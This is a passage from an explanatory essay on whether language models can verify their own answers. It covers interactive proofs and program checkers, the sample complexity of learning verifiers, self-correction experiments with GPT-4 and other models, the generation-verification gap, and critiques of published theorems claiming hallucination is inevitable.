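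The tour can have a short certificate if we weaken the meaning of "proof" to allow false certificates to exist, as long as finding one would take an infeasible amount of computing. *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) shows that every computation has a short certificate in this weaker sense, given either an idealised source of shared randomness or a new complexity assumption. That includes a search through all the tours, but someone has to carry out the search before they can produce the certificate.

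### Checkers that ask questions

A weak checker can do more if it can question whoever supplied the answer. In an interactive proof, a verifier exchanges messages with a more powerful prover and uses random questions to catch false claims. In *Delegating Computation* (2017), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum designed proofs in which the prover needs only polynomial time and the verifier runs in nearly linear time. According to *Constant-round interactive proof systems for AC0[2] and NC1*, their method covers every problem that suitably uniform circuits of bounded depth can solve.

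The verifier can delegate its own calculations to the prover. In some protocols, the verifier sends only random bits during the conversation and computes only at the end, when it decides whether to accept. The prover can write out that final computation step by step as a tableau, which the verifier then checks in constant depth. *Verifying and decoding in constant depth* (Goldwasser, Gutfreund and colleagues, 2007) studies interactive proofs in which the verifier is as weak as an NC0 circuit.

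A program checker is closer to a model checking its own bare answers. The checker is given a program's answer to one input and may run the same program on other inputs. *A (De)constructive Approach to Program Checking* (Gutfreund, Healy and colleagues, 2007) describes checkers that are provably shallower than the best possible program for the problem. For the hardest problems in NC1, which include the shell game, this result gives a randomised checker of constant depth.

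In the shell game, for example, the checker creates two new games of the same length as the original. For the first, it disguises the original by inserting a random shuffle and its reverse between each pair of neighbouring shuffles and adding one more random shuffle at the end. It then merges each original shuffle with the random ones beside it. The inserted pairs cancel, so the result is the original result followed by the last random shuffle, which the checker can undo. For the second game, it picks a random arrangement for each step and works out the shuffles that connect them, so it has the right answer from the start.

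Both games look like completely random lists of shuffles. The checker asks the model for the result of each game in a separate conversation. It accepts the original answer only if the disguised game leads to the same answer and the model gets the known game right.

Suppose the original answer is wrong, and the model gets a fraction δ of random games wrong. The check can miss the error only if the model gets the disguised game wrong and the known one right. The probability of this is at most δ(1 − δ), which is never more than 1/4. Ten repetitions lower that limit to about one in a million. However, the check will also reject many correct answers if the model often fails at random games.

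This doesn't contradict the argument about bare answers, because the checker uses the model's ability to solve the game. A single pass given only the question and the answer doesn't have that help.

### Learning to check

These results show that suitable checkers exist, but not how much data it takes to train one. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies verifiers that take a problem and a partial solution and check whether the latest step is valid.

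In the simplest setting, the verifier trains on solutions in which someone has marked the first faulty step. If H is the set of candidate verifiers and one of them is perfect, then (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) examples are enough to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a verifier with an error rate below ε. For 2^1,000 candidates, a 1% error rate and 95% confidence, that is about 70,000 solutions.

The guarantee covers only solutions from the same source as the training data. If a model revises its work each time the verifier rejects it, the new attempts may differ considerably from that data. Even without such a shift, repeated attempts make it more likely that the verifier will accept a faulty solution. If each of 100 independent faulty attempts has a 1% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one is accepted is about 63%.

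Balcan and colleagues therefore also study verifiers that, on most problems, reject every faulty solution, however it arose. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the training data include them all, the number of examples needed still grows with the logarithm of |H|. If there are many correct solutions and the learner sees one at random for each problem, the number needed can grow in proportion to |H|. With 2^1,000 candidates, collecting that many examples would be impossible, although some classes of verifier are easier to learn because of their structure.

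A good verifier can be as hard to obtain as a good generator. Suppose each problem has one approved solution, and the verifier rejects any departure from it as soon as it occurs. Anyone with this verifier can generate the solution by trying possible next steps at each point until the verifier accepts one. With 50,000 possible steps and a solution of 1,000 steps, this takes at most 50 million calls to the verifier. If the verifier is efficient and the number of possible steps is small, this method is an efficient generator. Besides checking logic, such a verifier must reject valid steps that lead nowhere.

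Checking becomes easier than generating if the verifier judges only complete solutions, or if there are too many possible steps to try. Balcan and colleagues give the example of logical formulas with exactly one satisfying assignment. A verifier can quickly test a complete assignment, but no efficient algorithm, even a randomised one, can find the assignment for every such formula unless RP = NP. RP is a class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve quickly.

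A later paper, *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), shows when a verifier can turn a weak generator into a strong one. The generator must have at least a fixed probability α of producing a correct next step whenever its work so far is correct. If α is 80%, it gets 100 steps in a row right about once in five billion attempts. With a perfect verifier that makes it retry each rejected step, it finishes all 100 after generating about 125 steps in total. A verifier can't help if the generator has no chance of getting some step right, but several generators can share the work as long as at least one of them is good enough at each step.

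A verifier's two kinds of mistake have very different effects. In the same example, a verifier that wrongly rejects 10% of correct steps raises the number of tries from 125 to about 139. One that wrongly accepts 1% of faulty steps lowers the chance of a correct solution to 78%. But forbidding wrong acceptances during learning can greatly increase the total number of mistakes. For some sets of 1,000 candidate verifiers, the learner may then make 999 mistakes before it settles on the right one, compared with about 10 if it treats both kinds of mistake equally. In one such set, allowing a single wrong acceptance reduces the total to one.

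The result depends on having an expert, or a collection of correct solutions, to settle which steps are right during training. The theorem also assumes that "correct" steps make progress. Otherwise, a generator that wrote only true but useless statements would pass every test and never finish. The verifier also needs to train on the attempts the generator makes in response to the verifier's own decisions. If it trains only on records of the generator working with an expert verifier, it may accept far more errors.

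A verifier also reduces the number of complete answers a model has to sample. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares majority voting with choosing the answer that a perfect scorer ranks highest. Let Δ be the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most common wrong one. Voting needs about 1/Δ² samples, and the scorer needs about 1/Δ. If Δ is 5%, voting needs roughly 400 samples and the scorer roughly 20. If the most common answer is wrong, taking more samples makes voting more likely to choose it, but a perfect scorer can still pick the correct answer if it is among the samples.

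### Premises and ordinary language

A checker that approves every step of an argument has established only that the conclusion follows from the premises. For example, there is no faulty step in "Every capital is its country's largest city, and Canberra is a capital, so Canberra is Australia's largest city," but the conclusion is false. A model needs to have learned something about Australia to recognize this, and a more powerful architecture would not supply that knowledge.

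Steps in ordinary language are also harder to separate than steps in a formal proof. *Verify to Amplify* assumes that a verifier can judge each step from the problem and the steps before it. But a word may change meaning from one page to another, and "the remaining cases are similar" may stand for pages of unwritten work. The verifier then has to supply the missing work, which may be as hard as solving the problem.

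Contradictions can escape a local check as well. "Anna is older than Ben", "Ben is older than Carl" and "Carl is older than Anna" can't all be true, although any two of them can. In a longer text, the smallest conflicting set may contain hundreds of statements. Deciding whether a collection of logical statements can all be true together is called the satisfiability problem. A situation in which they are all true is a certificate that they can be, but there may be no short proof that they can't.

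Translating an argument into a formal language such as Lean lets a simple program check every step. The translation then needs checking too, because a correct formal proof may prove a different statement from the one the user asked about. Balcan and colleagues note that even stating an informal problem formally can be difficult, and no formal checker can confirm that the two versions mean the same thing.

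## When models misjudge their own work, is limited power the cause?

A model that approves a wrong sum or rejects a valid plan may lack the computational power to judge correctly. A proof that the check fits within the computation available from the model's layers and any tokens it could write would rule this out, because some setting of the weights would then have succeeded. So would finding that the same architecture succeeds after different training or with a different prompt, since that also shows that suitable weights exist.

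Changing the prompt can mislead, though, because telling a model to reason first also gives it more serial steps. If it then succeeds, that doesn't show it could have succeeded in one pass. And neither test can prove that limited expressivity *is* the cause of a failure, because a model may fail a check for lack of training even when the check is, in theory, too long for one pass.

### Asking a model to think again

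By 2023, several groups had reported that models could improve their answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that much of the improvement came from outside help. They had each model answer a question, write feedback on its answer, and answer again with the feedback in view. Some earlier researchers had stopped this loop as soon as the answer matched the official one, so a right answer could never turn into a wrong one. With this stopping rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on the school word problems of GSM8K, and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

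The second gain takes little insight. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model that tried two of the other four at random whenever its first answer was wrong would find the right one half the time. Guessing this way would alone raise GPT-3.5's accuracy to about 88%.

Without the official answers, accuracy fell.

| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
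| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2 (70B) | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama-2 (70B) | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models "cannot properly judge the correctness of their reasoning". Lack of computing power can't explain the worst of these results, because GPT-3.5 had already answered three quarters of the CommonSenseQA questions correctly and would have got most of those right again if it had simply answered them afresh. Huang and colleagues suspect that the request for a review pushed the model towards another option, since the wrong ones often look relevant too. The wording of the request also mattered. After one review on GSM8K, Llama-2 scored 43.5% when the prompt asked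 it to report serious problems, and 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain.

*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) replied that self-correction works if the prompt is unbiased and the sampling temperature is zero, so that the model always picks its most likely token. Its evidence came from four models and six datasets, without error bars. But Huang and colleagues had already tested two models at temperature zero, with a prompt saying that the answer might be right or wrong. On 200 GSM8K questions, GPT-4-Turbo had three fewer correct answers after two reviews, which could be chance, but Llama-2 had 51 fewer.

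A transformer can be built to use reliable feedback. Huang, Li and colleagues constructed one that contains several specialist transformers and uses an outside score on each attempt to learn which specialist suits the question. It needs only a constant number of extra layers, though its width grows with the number of specialists. The proof assumes that the scores come from outside the transformer, but the models of 2023 failed at supplying those scores themselves.

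### Colourings, plans and the Game of 24

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on puzzles whose solutions a simple program can check. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a small network so that no two linked points match. In Blocksworld, the player lists the moves needed to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the names disguised, using words such as "succumb" for actions.

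GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it in a separate query, and tried again with its own criticism as feedback, for up to 15 rounds. In a second version, a program judged the solutions instead and reported the first error. In a third, GPT-4 made 15 fresh attempts without feedback, and the program picked out any correct one. The first four columns of numbers show the share of 100 puzzles solved. The last column comes from a separate test of GPT-4's verdicts.

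| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 as judge | Program as judge | 15 fresh attempts | Correct solutions that GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% | 21% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% | 96% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% | 15% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% | 97% |

On graph-colouring problems, GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct answer it found and usually finished with a worse one. Its judgments of whether a colouring was correct were right 72.4% of the time, less than the 76.4% it would have scored by rejecting every colouring.

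A transformer can check a graph colouring in a single pass by testing every link at once. One of the test graphs has only 14 points and 17 links, so limited expressivity can't explain GPT-4's mistakes in judging colourings. Its criticisms suggest a more mundane fault, because in about half of the 500 colourings it judged, it objected to a link that wasn't in the graph.

The two versions of Blocksworld support the same conclusion. They differ only in vocabulary, so a transformer that can check plans in one could check plans in the other if the vectors for the relevant words were swapped, without an added layer. Yet GPT-4 rejected 15% of the valid plans in one version and 97% in the other. In the Game of 24, it also sometimes gave the wrong verdict after calculating the right value. Of the expressions that equal 24, it calculated the value as 24 for 81.6% but marked only 79.1% as correct.

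### Approximate retrieval

Stechly and colleagues were sceptical from the start, because they think language models are better described as doing approximate retrieval. On this view, a model produces text like what followed similar prompts in its training, rather than carrying out a procedure, so it makes no difference that checking belongs to a lower complexity class than solving. If they are right, we should expect the collapse on Mystery Blocksworld, since few texts discuss plans in that vocabulary.

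Some of their own results fit this explanation less well. When they told GPT-4 to think step by step before giving a verdict, its accuracy on the Game of 24 rose from 87.0% to 98.8%, and the full loop with GPT-4 as judge solved 32% of the puzzles instead of 3%. This improvement looks more like calculation than recall. On colourings, however, the same change raised accuracy only to 77.6%, and GPT-4 still rejected 60% of the correct colourings.

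Later experiments tested whether models react to errors in their own working. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers planted mistakes in models' chains of thought and let the models continue. Even models without special training in reasoning could recover, sometimes by pointing out the mistake and sometimes by working around it without mentioning it. They probably could not do this without some sensitivity to whether a step is right.

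If approximate retrieval correctly describes GPT-4, the model had learned a poor substitute for a check that its architecture could express, so the failure was one of learnability.

### How to measure the gap between solving and checking

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) quantify the idea that checking is easier than solving. They have a model answer each question many times (128 in their experiments) and then judge each answer. Their measure, the generation-verification gap, is the accuracy of the answers the model accepts minus the accuracy of all its answers.

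Suppose that 60 of a model's 100 answers to a question are right, and that it accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It keeps 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of those it keeps are right, and the gap is 22 percentage points. In general, if a share p of the answers is right, and the model accepts right answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, then

gap = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f) − p = p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f)

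The gap is zero if the model accepts right and wrong answers equally often (t = f). It is also zero if the answers are all right or all wrong, because then there is nothing to choose between, so a gap of zero doesn't show that a model can't check answers. Song and colleagues therefore also report a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the room for improvement. In the example, the improvement is 22 points out of a possible 40, so the relative gap is about 55%.

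On school mathematics, the smallest models they tested had almost no gap, and with some ways of asking for a verdict the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in pretraining. Sudoku gave a stranger result. On 4 × 4 puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% and had a gap of 17 points, while the 7-billion-parameter model solved 2.1% and had no gap. Checking such a grid means looking for repeats in four rows, four columns and four boxes, which is well within reach of the smaller model's architecture. Song and colleagues suspect that models see plenty of checked mathematics in pretraining but few checked Sudokus, and that small models can't make up the difference by reasoning. (The smaller model also produced very few correct grids to find.)

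### Why the gap shrinks with training

One reason is that, by the formula, the gap in the example falls from 22 points to 3 if the model improves until 95% of its answers are right but still judges exactly as before.

Training a model on the answers it accepts shrinks the gap even faster. When Song and colleagues did this repeatedly with models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap on GSM8K fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every size. To see why, suppose the model always gives the same verdict on a given answer. After one round of perfect training, it gives only answers that it accepts, and in the example 82% of these are right. A second check rejects none of them, so the gap is zero, although the model is still wrong 18% of the time and accepts every mistake. The right answers it used to reject have also disappeared. Song and colleagues saw a sign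 of this loss, as the models became less likely to produce at least one right answer in a large number of attempts.

The gap between a model and its best available judge can shrink while the model becomes more accurate. When Feng and colleagues trained three small models on answers the models had produced together, accuracy rose by 2 to 4 points on average, depending on the test, and each model's gap fell by 26% to 40% in total.

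### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Training can open and then close a gap between a model's ability to confirm a plain fact and its ability to produce it, without any change to the model's architecture. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them as training went on. Every model could confirm a fact before it could produce it. With more training, most models could do both. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, the models lost most of their ability to produce the invented facts but kept some of their ability to confirm them. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well.

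The same pattern appears in larger models on real facts. When asked for the score of a basketball game from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When shown scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. Increasing its reasoning effort didn't meaningfully improve either skill, as one would expect if the model lacks knowledge rather than computation. It did make the model more likely to accept both true and false scores. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the gap is unlikely to be a fundamental limit of transformers.

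Song and colleagues had found gaps of less than one point on trivia questions, which seems to conflict with Davidson and colleagues' result. But Davidson and colleagues showed the model the right answer, whereas Song and colleagues had it choose among its own answers. A model that never produces the right answer can't benefit from being able to recognise it.

### Judging one's own answers and other models'

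*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) covered 37 models and nine tests. It compared models as judges of their own answers, answers from the same model family, and answers from other families. It measured verifier gain, which is in effect the same gap. Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other families. Better problem solvers were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Judges accepted more of another model's wrong answers when its solutions more closely resembled their own.

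Lu and colleagues describe this as a bias towards solutions that resemble the judge's own, but there is another possible explanation. A model's own mistakes are on questions it got wrong, and it may well make the same mistake when it checks them. Models from another family also get many questions wrong that the judge can answer. Similar models tend to fail on similar questions, so the correlation with resemblance would appear even if the judge had no preference.

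Limited power is a poor explanation for most of this. The judges could write up to 8,192 tokens before each verdict. Lu and colleagues also compared Qwen models before and after training that improves their reasoning but doesn't change their architecture. The trained models gained less from judging themselves and more from judging other families. One reason may be that they had already corrected the errors they could find while solving the problem, which left little for a second check to catch. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families.

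Complexity seemed to matter across tasks, contrary to the retrieval view. Gains were higher for Sudoku, 3-SAT and mathematics problems than for tests of factual knowledge. In Sudoku and 3-SAT, a solution is much easier to check than to find.

### Training a model to check

Most reinforcement learning on mathematics rewards a model for right answers and pays nothing for a right verdict on its own work. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tried the opposite. They trained two copies of each of three small Qwen2.5 models for 1,000 steps. One copy earned rewards for solving problems. The other earned them only for judging its own solutions, in batches that were half right and half wrong. (A program that compared each solution with a reference answer supplied the correct verdicts, so this training still needs outside information.)

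The copies that had never earned a reward for solving anything did about as well on six mathematics tests, with much shorter solutions.

| Model size | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens per problem, trained to solve | Tokens per problem, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
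| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Training to solve may not have added much, so the comparison is less dramatic than it looks. On one of the tests, MATH500, the smallest model scored 52.2% by majority vote before either kind of training, 54.2% after training to solve and 55.2% after training to judge. Alternating between the two gave higher averages than training to solve alone, at 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%.

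The effect on checking was larger. Chen and colleagues asked the models to judge solutions written by a different model. The smallest model's verdicts were right 45.6% of the time before training, 46.0% after training to solve and 62.3% after training to judge. The architecture and the limit on output length stayed the same, so the untrained model's poor verdicts were not due to limited expressivity. On this test, the largest model improved almost as much from training to solve (64.5% to 68.8%) as from training to judge (64.5% to 69.5%). This is an exception to Chen and colleagues' claim that learning to solve doesn't teach a model to check.

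When the researchers gave models partial solutions containing planted mistakes, the copy trained to judge also recovered from the mistakes more often than the other copy or the untrained model.

### Where limited computation could still be the cause

None of these failures needs a limit on expressivity to explain it, but most of the checks were short or left the model room to reason. The theory gives more reason for concern when a model must judge an answer to a long problem in one pass, especially if it sees only the answer and not the steps behind it.

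One of Song and colleagues' methods does use a single pass. The model writes nothing before its verdict, and the researchers measure the probability it assigns to the word "Correct". On GSM8K, this method produced gaps of 2.4 to 5.3 points for Qwen-2 models, larger than those from written checks at three of the four sizes, but it produced none for some other models. The GSM8K solutions are short and include their working, so a single pass can check the steps in parallel.

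To check an answer without seeing the working, a model has to solve the problem again. An 80-layer model has enough depth to do that for the shell game, but it may not for a large logic circuit whose longest path runs through thousands of gates. If a user supplies the inputs and asks for a one-word verdict on a claimed output, the model has only its layers to work with, and nobody knows a general way to evaluate such a circuit in a hundred layers. The same difficulty arises if the model can write a few tokens but far fewer than the calculation needs.

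To test whether this happens in practice, researchers could give a model increasingly long problems of this kind and ask for a verdict under three conditions: immediately with only the answer, immediately with the full working attached, and after the model has written as much as it needs. If limited computation is the cause, accuracy should fall sharply with length only in the first condition. Deeper models should stay accurate on longer problems, and extra training on immediate verdicts should eventually stop helping. He and colleagues found part of this pattern in the shell game, but they tested solving rather than checking. The self-checking experiments described above didn't vary length, depth and working together, so they can't show where such a limit begins to affect verdicts.

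## Do published proofs show that models must err or cannot check themselves?

A proof might show that every possible model will fail, which no experiment can do. Since 2024, several groups have published theorems and concluded from them that language models must make mistakes, can't catch their own mistakes, or both. Newspapers and surveys have repeated these conclusions without the premises they depend heavily on.

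### The cost of one token

Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations* that a model can't correctly carry out a task described in its prompt if the task needs more operations than the model performs. To process N tokens, each represented by a vector of d entries, a model does on the order of N²·d operations, whatever the text is about. Their theorem is that a model, or an agent built on one, "will unavoidably hallucinate" when given a task "of complexity O(n³) or higher", where n is the size of the problem and is smaller than N. They add that a second model can't catch the error, since checking the answer would generally take as long as producing it and the second model has the same limit on operations.

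The premise about fixed cost is sound. Sikka and Sikka measured about 109 billion operations for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on any prompt of 17 tokens, whether it concerned renewable energy or algebra. (Nearly all of this is multiplication by the weights. For so short a prompt, N²·d is less than a million.)

But N²·d is the amount of computation for one token, and the model can use its whole response to do the task. In a discussion of *Hallucination Stations* on the forum Lobsters, the user hwayne compared the paper's argument to claiming that a processor can't sort a list because it does only a constant amount of work in each clock cycle.

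Sikka and Sikka's first example has this flaw. The task is to list all n^k strings of k tokens from a set of n tokens, and they conclude that a model can't do this once n^k exceeds its computation budget. But the model runs a separate pass for each token of the list, so the budget grows with the list. With two tokens and k = 14, the full list with separators takes about 246,000 tokens, which would just fit in a window of 256,000. With k = 15 it wouldn't fit, but the obstacle would be the size of the window rather than a lack of computation. They also extend the claim to counting the strings, but that number is just n^k, or 1,024 when n is 2 and k is 10.

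They anticipate the objection that reasoning models write thousands of tokens before answering. They promise a more rigorous analysis, but their intuition is that the extra tokens don't overcome the limits, because each step still performs the same limited amount of computation, which may be less than that step requires, and because models can generate far too few tokens for many complex tasks.

The first reason fails for any polynomial-time task, because Merrill and Sabharwal's construction splits the computation into steps that one pass can do. The second is a real constraint. The Floyd–Warshall algorithm, another of Sikka and Sikka's examples, finds the shortest routes between all pairs of places, and for 100 places it makes a million updates. A model that wrote out each update would need several times more tokens than a 256,000-token window can hold. It could still use a shorter method,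 summarise as it goes, or run a program.

The number of tokens a model will use is also hard to predict from a task's worst-case running time. *LLM Complexity* (2026) reports little relation between the two in tests of five open models on twelve algorithmic tasks, at ten sizes each. The models may have found shortcuts or given up early, so the result doesn't show that their token budgets were large enough.

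Sikka and Sikka concede that several models working together can do more than one model can. But a model that runs many times is formally much the same as several copies taking turns, so this concession undermines most of what the theorem was supposed to establish about agents.

### What the time hierarchy theorem proves

The theorem's proof relies entirely on the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Roughly, the hierarchy theorem is that algorithms can solve more problems when they are allowed more time. For example, some yes-or-no problems can be solved in n³ steps but not in n². A problem with a familiar cubic algorithm isn't necessarily one of them, because a faster algorithm may exist.

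Matrix multiplication, Sikka and Sikka's second example, illustrates this. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37 when, in October 2026, OpenAI published a method that needs only about n^2.25 operations for large matrices. Outside researchers have since proved the result again. In November OpenAI added a proof that no method does better, so the exponent is exactly 9/4 (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, November 2026).

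Even the schoolbook method is within the budget of a single pass, because the model has to read the matrices first. They have 2n² entries, so the prompt has at least that many tokens, and N² is at least 4n⁴. For n = 100, the schoolbook method takes a million multiplications, and N² is 400 million even before we multiply it by d. Sikka and Sikka predict failure when the sides of the matrices exceed the size of the model's vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000, two such matrices have five billion entries and fit in no current window. (Having enough operations doesn't guarantee that a pass can arrange them usefully. But each entry of the product is a sum of products, and the TC0 construction handles those.)

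A narrower version of the theorem is true. An ordinary computer can simulate one pass of a fixed-size transformer on N input tokens in about N² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the transformer's numbers have logarithmic precision and its position vectors are easy to compute. The time hierarchy theorem then implies that there is a problem that some program can solve in N³ steps but that no such transformer can solve in one pass at every input length. The proof relies on no unproved conjecture, but the problem it constructs is artificial, since it involves simulating a program for a set number of steps and reversing its answer. If the response may have t tokens, the same argument works with (N + t)² in place of N². In that form it applies to anything that runs under a time limit, not just to transformers.

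Sikka and Sikka's paper attracted little notice until Wired covered it some months later. Futurism then ran Landymore's article *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*, which described the complexity at which models fail as "pretty low". Even if the paper's theorem were correct, it wouldn't support that headline, because plenty of functional work takes far less than cubic time.

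### Checking a product and checking a tour

The argument about verification has a separate fault, which hwayne also pointed out. A problem can take exponential time to solve but polynomial time to check. Sikka and Sikka's own example, matrix multiplication, is easier to check than to solve. To test a claim that A times B equals C, a checker picks a random vector r of 0s and 1s, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is wrong, the two sides differ with probability at least one half. This method, which Rūsiņš Freivalds found in the 1970s, takes about 3n² multiplications. For n = 1,000, twenty repetitions take 60 million, compared with a billion for the schoolbook product, and miss an error at most about once in a million times. No known method computes the product in a fixed multiple of n² operations, so for large enough matrices, checking takes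 fewer operations than any known way of solving.

Sikka and Sikka's main example of a hard check is the claim that a round trip through n cities is the shortest. In the worst case, this is hard for every known checker, not just for transformers. They also exaggerate the difficulty by ruling out bounds and shortcuts, so that the checker has to compare about 10^17 routes for 20 cities. A standard method stores the best partial route through each subset of cities and takes about n²·2^n steps. For 20 cities, that is about 420 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds.

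### A truth built to contradict the model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a much more general argument that doesn't depend on layers, attention or how long the model takes. They treat a language model as a computable function from input strings to output strings, and the truth as another function, f, that gives the one correct output for each input. They say a model hallucinates if, however much it is trained, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

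The proof uses diagonalisation, Georg Cantor's method for showing that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose we list all the models in some class, such as those that run in polynomial time, with a separate entry for each stage of training. We also list all possible questions. Then we define f as follows:

- The correct answer to question 0 is anything other than what model 0 answers.
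- The correct answer to question 1 is anything other than what model 1 answers.
- In general, the correct answer to question i differs from the answer of model i.

Every model on the list now gets at least one question wrong. If the correct answer to question i must differ from the answers of models 0 through i, then model k gets question k and every later question wrong, so each model makes infinitely many mistakes. A program can compute f by running the models, but that program can't be on the list.

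To cover models outside any such list, Xu and colleagues apply the argument to each computable model separately. For every model, there is a computable truth on which it errs infinitely often. That truth depends on the model, and for any one computable truth, the program that computes it gets every answer right.

The mathematics is correct, but Xu and colleagues make a weak inference when they argue that hallucination must be inevitable in the real world because the formal world is part of it. The proof defines the correct answers so that they differ from the model's, but the capital of France is the same whatever a model answers. The theorem shows that no model could be right in every possible world, but a model only has to be right in the actual world to be useful. Even a model used as a general problem solver can fail at some computable functions without failing at any that people ask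 about.

The theorem also doesn't imply that errors are frequent. Model k is wrong from question k onwards, but k can be enormous. The list even includes a huge lookup table with the right answer to every prompt that fits in a context window.

Xu and colleagues derive a corollary about self-checking: "All computable LLMs cannot prevent themselves from hallucinating." A model combined with its own review process is still a computable function, so there is some possible set of correct answers for which the combination makes errors. The same is true of two models that check each other, or of a person who follows a fixed rulebook. The corollary rules out a self-check that removes every error whatever the correct answers are. It sets no limit below 100% on the share of mistakes that a check could catch in practice.

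*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, nevertheless treats the result as an inherent limit that models "cannot fully self-correct", and recommends outside help such as retrieval and human oversight. The advice may be good, but the reasoning behind it depends entirely on the word "fully", since a model that cannot correct all its errors may still correct many of them.

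Xu and colleagues are more careful in their discussion than in their title. They acknowledge that the theory doesn't account for errors on problems within a model's computational abilities, which would include most invented dates and references. They also consider their theorem inapplicable to a model with an outside source of knowledge about f, such as a database. (An outside source that is itself just another fixed program, with no special access to the truth, wouldn't escape the argument.)

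They also allow for abstention. Under their formal definition, "I don't know" is an error whenever f has another answer, but they write that a model that never answers "will never hallucinate", and that a model may refuse any number of questions before answering one. Once it answers a question outside its training data, that answer is wrong under some possible truth. But in the actual world, a model that answers only when it has a certificate it can check could be right every time.

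### Infinitely many errors with a tiny total probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that every model errs on infinitely many inputs. They prove a stronger version, in which a single set of correct answers makes every computable model err on infinitely many inputs. Those answers can't be computable, because a program that computed them would be a model that never errs. But they argue that counting inputs is the wrong way to measure the problem.

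For example, suppose half of all questions asked are one token long, a quarter are two tokens long, an eighth are three tokens long, and so on. A model that is wrong on every question longer than 20 tokens is wrong on infinitely many possible questions, but it errs on only about one in a million of the questions it is asked.

Suzuki and colleagues prove that, whatever the correct answers are and however the questions are distributed, training can make the probability of an error as small as we like, provided that the training examples are correct, come from the same distribution as the questions, and are numerous enough. The model in the proof is a "rote memorizer" that stores the correct answer to every question in its training data and outputs an empty string for anything else. With enough examples, it has almost certainly seen every question below a certain length, and longer questions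 are so rare that getting them wrong adds little to the probability of an error.

Nobody could train this model. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, questions of up to ten tokens and an error rate of about 1%, the formula in the proof gives a training set of about 10^56 examples. Suzuki and colleagues also show that no other method can do much better without further assumptions about language. They offer the memoriser only as a counterexample. Diagonalisation can't be why a model often errs in practice, because the diagonal argument also applies to the memoriser, which hardly ever errs. The cause has to lie in the data or the algorithm, and Suzuki and colleagues count the amount of computation required as part of the algorithm.

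*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) replies to results of this kind. It describes them as assuming a closed world, in which the training data represent the situations the model will meet. The paper argues that errors are inevitable in an open world, since "no finite past can guarantee correctness in an infinite future". Suzuki and colleagues explicitly excluded open-world situations from their theorem, so the two positions are compatible. But the open-world argument is about induction, and it applies to people and weather forecasts as much as to transformers. A model trained in June can't know who won a match in July, however much computing power it has, but it could still decline to guess.

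### Numbers given as programs

Sikka and Sikka's argument would make checking about as hard as solving. Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) claim in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* that detecting errors can be strictly harder than solving the problem, even when the checker has a correct solution.

The result depends on an unusual setting. The AI is a Turing machine with unlimited time and memory, and it must accept inputs of any length. The problems are simple arithmetic, but the numbers in them may be given as computer programs that output closer fractions when asked for more precision. Many programs can describe the same number, just as 1 and 0.999… do.

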